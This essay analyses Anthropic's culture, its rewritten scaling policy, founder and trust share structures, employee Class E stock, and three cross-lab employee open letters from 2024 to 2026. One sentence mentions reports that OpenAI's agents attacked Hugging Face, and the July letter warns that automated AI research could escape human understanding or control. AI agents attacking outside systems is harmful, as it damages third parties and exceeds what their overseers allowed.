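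Anthropic is growing so fast that its interviews probably affect shared values more than anything it teaches people later. Suppose that 63% of the staff are new each year, that recruits start at 0.4 on the same 0-to-1 scale of shared values as before, and that existing staff close half of their gap to 1 each year. The company's average would then settle at about 0.54. If more teaching led existing staff to close three-quarters of the gap, the average would rise only to 0.58. If the company instead selected recruits who start at 0.8, the average would settle at about 0.85.

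These scores are invented, and real interviews may not select so well. Anthropic grew by about 3,340 people in the year to September 2026. If it also lost about 11% of its staff, the rate implied by its past retention, it had to hire roughly 370 more to replace them, or about ten people a day in total. Many of the interviewers must have been fairly new. Candidates can also find out which answers the company likes, and they had a strong reason to once its shares became so valuable.

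### Forty per cent of the chief executive's time

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent a third of his time, or perhaps 40%, making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Every two weeks he stands in front of the company with a three- or four-page document and talks about its models, its products and the wider world. He said he tried to tell staff the truth, admit problems and avoid corporate language.

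A talk takes as much preparation for 5,000 people as for 500, so this method works well as a company grows. But each employee has fewer chances to speak. If staff could ask ten questions at each talk, they could ask 260 a year, which is more than two per person in a company of 100 but one for every 20 people in a company of 5,300.

The talks may also increase the founders' influence more than that of other early employees. In a small company, newcomers learn how things work from whoever sits next to them, but at Anthropic they can learn it from the chief executive, who may be able to pass on the original values without help from someone who joined in 2022.

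Amodei's figure is his own estimate of his effort, and it doesn't show how well the effort works. Better evidence would come from a decision in which keeping the original values required a sacrifice.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued it at about $4 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's commitments, quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards did not keep up with the models. The essay compares this with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. It also cites a longtime critic of the company, who said employees had told him more than a dozen times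 that the policy "binds them to a mast".

This account is second-hand and comes from a critic, but it suggests that some employees took the pledge as a firm promise. Some may have joined because of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for improving its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

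Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. This is a serious argument, but a competitor will nearly always be close behind. A promise to pause is most useful when the company would lose a lot by pausing, and the new condition removes the promise in those circumstances.

Staff had no formal part in the decision. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. No staff vote or organised protest over the rewrite is publicly known. Managers may have consulted employees privately, and some employees probably objected, since the company encourages frank discussion.

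Anthropic's workforce grew roughly tenfold between the two versions, but newcomers don't seem to have caused the change. At least one founder defended it in public, and the new condition is explicitly about competitors. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework ten months earlier. The people with the most influence changed their policy, and perhaps their minds, and there is no sign that later recruits overruled them.

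Growth may have mattered indirectly by making a pause more expensive. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion by May 2026. Its value had risen to about 240 times its 2023 level, growing much faster than its headcount. A pause in 2026 could have cost thousands of employees a large part of their savings, while one in 2023 would have disappointed a few investors and customers.

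### People who left in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned two weeks before the company published the new policy. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't blame a particular decision, so the letter isn't evidence that he was protesting the policy change, though he may have known it was coming.

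Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had ignored his concerns or he simply thought nobody should build such systems.

Two public resignations are a tiny part of the roughly 370 departures expected in a year. Other employees may have left quietly for the same reasons, and some critics may have stayed because they were waiting to sell their shares. There is no count of Anthropic's safety researchers like the one Kokotajlo gave for OpenAI, so we can't tell whether they left more often than their colleagues.

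All seven co-founders have stayed. Newmoney observes that Anthropic called this unusual for the industry, an indirect criticism of OpenAI, which has lost most of its founders. Some safety-focused researchers have also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Jan Leike joined within weeks of resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic evidently still had a good reputation with someone in his position. But the founders' loyalty shows little about Anthropic's other early employees, who have far less power over what the company does.

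### One share with 50.1% of the votes

That power used to be informal. The founders had no extra votes before the stock-market listing, and their stakes were small for technology founders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The first draft of the prospectus contained no special share for them. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts, found that Anthropic added one in a later amendment.

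The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share pays them nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of any directors the trust doesn't choose.

The Class F share's votes increase with the number of Class A votes. If shareholders hold 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share has 1,004, and if Anthropic issues another 500 Class A shares, the Class F share has 1,506. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, based on the final prospectus, that selling new stock therefore can't reduce the founders' majority.

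The seven founders decide together how to use the share:

1. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, whatever their number of Class A shares.
2. A majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct all 50.1%. Some decisions need a larger majority.
3. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40, the Class F votes split in the same proportion.

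The third rule gives public shareholders the final say when the founders disagree among themselves. Employees share in that say only through any Class A shares they own.

The arrangement has no fixed end date, but a countdown to its end starts once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, the countdown lasts 450 days, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders' control would therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Business Standard reported before the filing that a founder must also keep a minimum number of shares to remain eligible.

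The minimum seems to be low. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away as much as 98% without losing a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that the seven together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. After giving away 80%, they would own about 2% and still control most of the votes. Two charities have also given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

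Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic divides this control among seven people, while many other companies give it to one.

Joining early wasn't enough to get a share of this power. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company admits that people often call him a co-founder. But Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that he isn't a member of Founder LLC and has no part in the 50.1%. The Class F share protects seven people from dilution, but not Mann, who arrived at almost the same time.

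### The trust that chooses most directors

Despite the founders' majority, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors because it holds the only Class T share. The share has no economic value or expiry date and carries no vote on general matters. Like the Class F share, it keeps its power however many shares Anthropic sells or people it hires.

The trust's authority at first grew with the company. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a study of the company's earlier legal documents, quotes a clause that tied one stage of the arrangement to Anthropic having raised $6 billion. A trust that gains seats as a company raises money can offset some of the new investors' influence.

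The trust doesn't manage the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To remove him, it would have to choose directors willing to do so. The trust receives advance notice of certain important steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

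Shortly before the stock-market listing, the trust had less control than its formal majority implied. loops lists seven board seats, of which the trust could fill four, but one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Amodei could break a three-to-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on releasing a model.

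Employees have no seat on the trust. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and they aren't supposed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. Lichtenberg names the four in office in October 2026, with a fifth place vacant:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
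- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees are very experienced, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be better at noticing that a company is behaving irresponsibly than at judging a technical dispute about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's early safety researchers would know more, but they own shares and work for the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

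The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's independence rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

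When the founders' Class F share ends, the trust will keep its right to choose most directors, and Class A shareholders will elect the rest. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so outsiders won't be able to replace all the shareholder-elected directors in one year.

### Stock for employees

Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. On the cover of its prospectus, the company describes the stock as having no economic rights and voting only on "certain limited matters". Employees can't sell it or receive dividends from it.

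That description leaves open how many votes each employee gets. One commentator who read the filing closely concluded that votes are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. On this reading, an employee who has pledged 100,000 shares gets about ten times as many votes as one who has pledged 10,000, and someone who has pledged nothing gets few or none.

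The allotment probably favours early employees, who generally have more to give because they received their shares when the price was low. Anthropic has matched some of its employees' donations, reportedly on more generous terms for those who joined early. Many of its first recruits also had links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give away much of their income and takes the risks of advanced AI seriously.

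The same commentator reports that Class E expires when the founders' Class F share does. Rijo found that an employee also loses it by going to work for a competitor. If both accounts are right, employees keep these votes only if they don't join a rival lab, and only until about a year and a half after fewer than three founders remain.

### One vote each or votes by pledged shares

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 750 of whom joined early. That is 15%, about the share of Anthropic's September 2026 staff who probably joined before 2025. Suppose also that 60% of the early employees have pledged an average of 400,000 shares each, and 30% of the later ones have pledged an average of 20,000 each.

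The early group has then pledged 180 million shares (450 × 400,000) and the later group 25.5 million (1,275 × 20,000). The early group would have 15% of the votes if each employee had one vote, and 88% if each pledged share carried one.

The lab then hires another 5,000 people. Its shares have become more expensive, so the recruits receive fewer. Thirty percent of them pledge 5,000 shares each, which adds only 7.5 million votes. Later, half of the early employees who made pledges join competitors and lose their votes.

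| Early employees' share of the vote | One vote per employee | One vote per pledged share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff | 15% | 88% |
| After hiring another 5,000 | 7.5% | 85% |
| After 225 early employees join competitors | 5.4% | 73% |

Doubling the workforce halves early employees' share of the vote under the first rule but hardly changes it under the second, which allots votes by pledged shares. The second rule still protects their influence much better after many of them leave.

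Early employees are protected from dilution mainly because they pledged more shares each. If everyone who pledged, including new recruits, had given 20,000 shares, the early group would start with 26% of the votes and fall to 14%. If early employees were more likely to pledge but gave no more shares each, they would still do better than under one vote per person, but hiring would dilute them almost as quickly.

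Voting by pledged shares can also concentrate power within the early group. Suppose ten of the 450 early employees who made pledges had pledged 9 million shares each, together half of the group's total. After the second round of hiring, those ten would have 42% of all votes, while the 300 early employees who pledged nothing would have none. A safety researcher who had just joined and pledged 5,000 shares would have one-eightieth as many votes as the average early donor.

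### Overruling the trust

The commentator also thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders can't do so with the Class F share alone, because its 50.1% doesn't count in the election of the trust's directors. Any such power would have to come from a separate rule.

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust, according to loops. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any method of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it had said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

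The weakness of the 2023 rule was that a few large investors might assemble the required votes and remove the main obstacle to higher profits. Giving the decision to the founders and employees would make that much harder, particularly since Amazon and Google now hold mostly Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

The commentator's reading is compatible with Business Standard, which reported a month before the filing that the employee stock provided tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. A tie-breaker could mean, for example, that employees must approve a decision the founders have already made, or that they choose between the founders and the trust when the two disagree. Neither source indicates that employees could start such a vote themselves.

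The power to overrule the trust could help or harm safety. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive for taking too many risks. The founders could ask employees to use their votes to help reverse the decision, much as OpenAI's staff helped reverse one in 2023 by threatening to resign. During that crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, but employees with a legal right to overrule the trust could do something similar.

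If the trustees, who choose their own successors, instead appointed directors who cared only about profit, founders and employees could use the same power to defend the company's original purpose. A pledge-based vote would suit this case well, because the people who had promised to give away the most money would have the most votes.

### Employees who disagree with the founders

In both cases employees would be on the founders' side. If early staff thought Amodei and his colleagues were releasing a dangerous model, Class E would give them no obvious way to stop it. They couldn't outvote the founders on general matters, and they don't choose the trust's directors. Managers and the board decide whether to release a model, so shareholders wouldn't normally vote on it.

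For example, the board had the authority to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including its pledge to pause. Even if Class E had existed in February 2026 and early employees had held 88% of it, Anthropic could have rewritten the policy without asking them.

Class E might have some effect even if employees never use it. Founders who may one day need their staff's votes have a reason to stay on good terms with the largest donors, and trustees may avoid decisions they expect founders and employees to reverse. This effect is likely to be small if the matters Class E votes on rarely arise. Class E has existed only since the listing, so there has not yet been a contested vote to show how it works.

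It is also uncertain whether people who pledge shares care more about safety. Someone who has promised away 80% of their stake has less to lose personally if a delay lowers the share price, which should make it easier to vote for caution. But a donor who wants to fund malaria nets may still want the highest possible price. Others give for tax reasons or because the company matches their donation. And a researcher who joined only to prevent a catastrophe may have no shares to pledge. Coxon presumably had few or none, since he left before his equity vested.

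Employees who disagree with the founders can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. Those who moved to a competitor would lose their Class E votes, but Class E stock has no economic value, so unvested shares are probably a much stronger reason to stay.

The seven founders have protected their own influence more than that of their first hires. They keep their majority on every general matter however many people Anthropic hires. Early employees have votes on only a short list of questions, and those votes end when the founders' control ends. After that, the trust would choose most of Anthropic's directors and public shareholders would choose the rest. An employee who had been there since 2021 would have no more votes than anyone else with the same number of Class A shares.

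## Open letters signed across companies

An Anthropic employee who disagrees with the founders can't outvote them but can criticise them in public, which is less risky in a group. Some staff have looked for that group outside their own company, and between June 2024 and July 2026, people from rival labs signed three joint letters. Thirteen people signed the first, asking employers to change their own rules. The last had 1,386 signatories, but they were asking the US government for help, and two employers publicly supported them.

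| | Right to Warn | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 June 2024 | Late February 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Demand | Freedom to report risks | No use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Tools for slowing AI development |
| Signatories | 13 | 900 to 1,000 | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 |
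| Anonymous | 46% | About half | 24% at launch |
| Employers' reaction | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline | OpenAI sought a contract with similar limits | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Result | Partial changes, with several causes | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon | Proposals and voluntary steps by December 2026 |

### Thirteen people in 2024

Of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and had little obligation to share what they knew. Confidentiality agreements stopped many employees from warning the public. Whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

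They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies wouldn't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay or shares that people had already earned.
2. Current and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies wouldn't retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

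Four of the five current employees who signed did so anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. The four anonymous current employees all worked at OpenAI and made up about 0.4% of its staff of just over 1,000. With so few signatures, the letter relied on the signatories' inside knowledge and on endorsements from the famous AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

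According to press reports at the time, OpenAI replied that staff already had an anonymous hotline. In May, before the letter appeared, the company had begun releasing former employees from promises not to criticise it. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The law covers part of what the signatories wanted, though many other people had also campaigned for it. In 2026, Google DeepMind's contracts still included a lifetime ban on criticism by employees.

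### Google and OpenAI staff on the Pentagon dispute

Fanpage.it's *L'IA non deve uccidere* reports that in February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic an ultimatum to remove limits on military use of its models. Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and negotiated with Google and OpenAI instead.

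Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The organisers verified each signatory but let them stay anonymous, and about half did.

The signatories believed the government was using each company's fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The companies face the problem Granovetter described in people who wait for one another. If Google and OpenAI would each refuse as long as the other did, knowing each other's position could help both keep refusing. But if each would like to win a contract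 that the other has turned down, learning that its rival will refuse makes accepting more attractive.

The number of signatures rose quickly. On Friday 27 February, Lee (2026) counted 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI, and Fanpage.it gave a total of 415. By Saturday there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, a weak source, though its figures fit the trend. Press reports from March give totals of nearly 900 and nearly 1,000, including some former employees.

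OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that Saturday. Altman had told staff that he wanted a contract with the same limits as Anthropic's, The Decoder reported, so he could argue that OpenAI had respected the signatories' main concern. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* confirms that OpenAI officially kept restrictions on surveillance and weapons, but notes doubts that they would survive changes in the law. Google's agreement in April allowed use for any lawful purpose, which was further from what the signatories had asked for.

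Some employees did more than sign the letter. Staff from both companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts. These were individual decisions, and the letter itself contained no threat to resign or strike.

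### A request to Washington

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared soon after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or make any requests of their employers.

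They turned to a government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. All the labs might be better off slowing down together, but a lab can gain by carrying on if the others slow down, and it falls behind if it stops while they carry on. An agreement therefore needs a way to check that everyone keeps to it. Rival companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

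OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the day after it appeared. Anthropic noted in its statement that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had also signed, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

The cautious wording attracted people with very different opinions. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories from the first day, along with 70 personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

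Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter understated the danger. The blogger Zvi quotes this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and partly agrees, but thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

### Participation rates by employer

On its first day, the letter had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller labs and from large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and about a dozen employers were represented in all. According to Willison, the total reached 1,324 by early August. It later rose to 1,386.

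| Letter | Employer | Signatories | Staff | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | OpenAI, current staff | 4 | Just over 1,000 | 0.4% |
| We Will Not Be Divided | OpenAI | 98 | About 4,500 | 2.2% |
| We Will Not Be Divided | Google | 573 | About 187,000 | 0.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, at launch | Anthropic | 533 | About 4,450 | 12% |
| Pacing the Frontier, at launch | OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 to 6,000 | 5.5% to 7.3% |
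| Pacing the Frontier, at launch | Google DeepMind | At most 191 | About 5,600 | At most 3.4% |

The count of 98 OpenAI signatures on the Pentagon letter comes from a forum post, *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*, and may include former staff. Anthropic's headcount of 4,450 is an estimate for late July that assumes steady growth over the year to September. OpenAI's range runs from its March headcount to the number its hiring plan implied for late July. DeepMind's headcount dates from March 2025, and some of the 191 signatories from Google worked outside DeepMind.

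Zvi reproduces a different calculation by Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn and got signing rates of 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Trask's headcount of 10,473 for OpenAI is more than twice the last figure reported in the press, so his rate for that company is probably too low. Both methods put the labs in the same order.

The later total of 1,386 signatories has no published breakdown by employer. Anthropic had 5,300 staff in September 2026, OpenAI had 4,500 in March and DeepMind had roughly 6,000 in 2025, which adds up to about 15,800. If every signatory had worked at one of these three labs, they would have been about 9% of the staff. This upper bound falls to 8% if OpenAI had 6,000 employees, and rises to 9.5% with the July estimate for Anthropic and the older figure of 5,600 for DeepMind. The true rate was lower, since 80 of the first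 1,134 signatories worked for other companies. By comparison, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter of November 2023.

Headcount growth explains little of the increase in signatures. At the 2024 participation rate, OpenAI would have supplied 18 to 24 signatories in July 2026, but it supplied 330. The letters' demands probably mattered more. OpenAI's total more than tripled between the Pentagon letter, which opposed a deal its management wanted, and the July letter, which its management supported. Google's total fell from 573 to 191, but the Pentagon letter was open to all Google staff, while the July letter was meant for people at frontier AI companies.

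### Early employees and safety researchers among the signatories

The July list includes no start dates, so it can't show whether early employees were more likely to sign. At its past rate of attrition, Anthropic would still have had about 780 employees who joined before 2025. Anywhere from none to all of its 533 signatories could have come from that group. At least four of the seven founders who control the company signed, compared with 12% of its staff, but founders aren't typical early employees.

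Some signatories were recent recruits, including the safety researchers Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI later dismissed both, along with a third safety researcher who had signed, Jasmine Wang. Their signatures are unlikely to have caused the dismissals, since hundreds of colleagues and the chief scientist had also signed.

The signatories' job titles show that support extended beyond research. Many of the best-known signatories are safety researchers, such as Jan Leike at Anthropic and Anca Dragan at Google, but the list also includes recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and an OpenAI lawyer. Most people gave only their employer or the title "member of technical staff", which covers many jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Calculating a participation rate for safety staff would also require their total number, which none of the labs publishes.

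The 2024 letter better fits the idea that early safety staff took the lead. Kokotajlo and Saunders had both worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo had joined before ChatGPT was released. But most of the signers had already left their employers, which made it easier for them to speak.

At least three of the 13 also signed in July 2026. Neel Nanda was still at DeepMind, while Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Departures had weakened OpenAI's safety group, but they also meant that employees at different labs had former colleagues in common.

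### What had followed by December 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. Altman agreed, and OpenAI later gave outside assessors some access to its work. In late November, according to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI suggested that other labs publish the same measure so that people could see how fast the technology was improving.

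More than four months after the letter, Amodei was still arguing about what legislation should say. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes the second essay Amodei published, at the start of December, with five elements that he thought any effective AI law should contain. A shared measure and outside assessors would help to monitor a slowdown, but they can't make every company slow down at once. The labs also kept competing, and Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November alone.

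It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. Altman had already discussed the pace of development with White House officials, and the attack on Hugging Face would have alarmed people anyway. The letter may still have made it easier for executives to speak by showing them that many of their own researchers agreed.

### Numbers without a threat

A sceptic could say that the letters gave employees no power. Employees have leverage when they can harm their employer's business, as OpenAI's staff could when they threatened to leave for Microsoft. None of the three letters contained such a threat. The Pentagon letter opposed the employers' plans, but both companies signed contracts. The July letter attracted more people, but Anthropic and OpenAI had nothing to concede. A rule that slowed every lab equally might even suit the companies in the lead. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and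 “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) makes a related criticism of the July letter and of another industry letter in favour of openly available models.

The evidence supports this view as far as employers are concerned. But a letter can influence a government without a threat, because the signatories know things that officials don't. Officials have more trouble dismissing the danger as an outsider's fantasy when the people who train the models write that they may lose control of them. Anthropic's head of pretraining, Nicholas Joseph, wrote in his comment that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month. That is useful evidence for a government whether or not his employer approves.

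Growth may also help in a way that participation rates don't measure. Oliver and Marwell's main worry about large groups was that the few people willing to act might never find one another. The July list gave the names and employers of 867 people willing to express concern in public. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already published their own joint letter during the Pentagon dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

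By early December, the July contacts hadn't led to a more forceful joint action. At least five signatories had left their jobs, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Sofia Liguori of DeepMind, but no mass resignation followed at any of the three labs.
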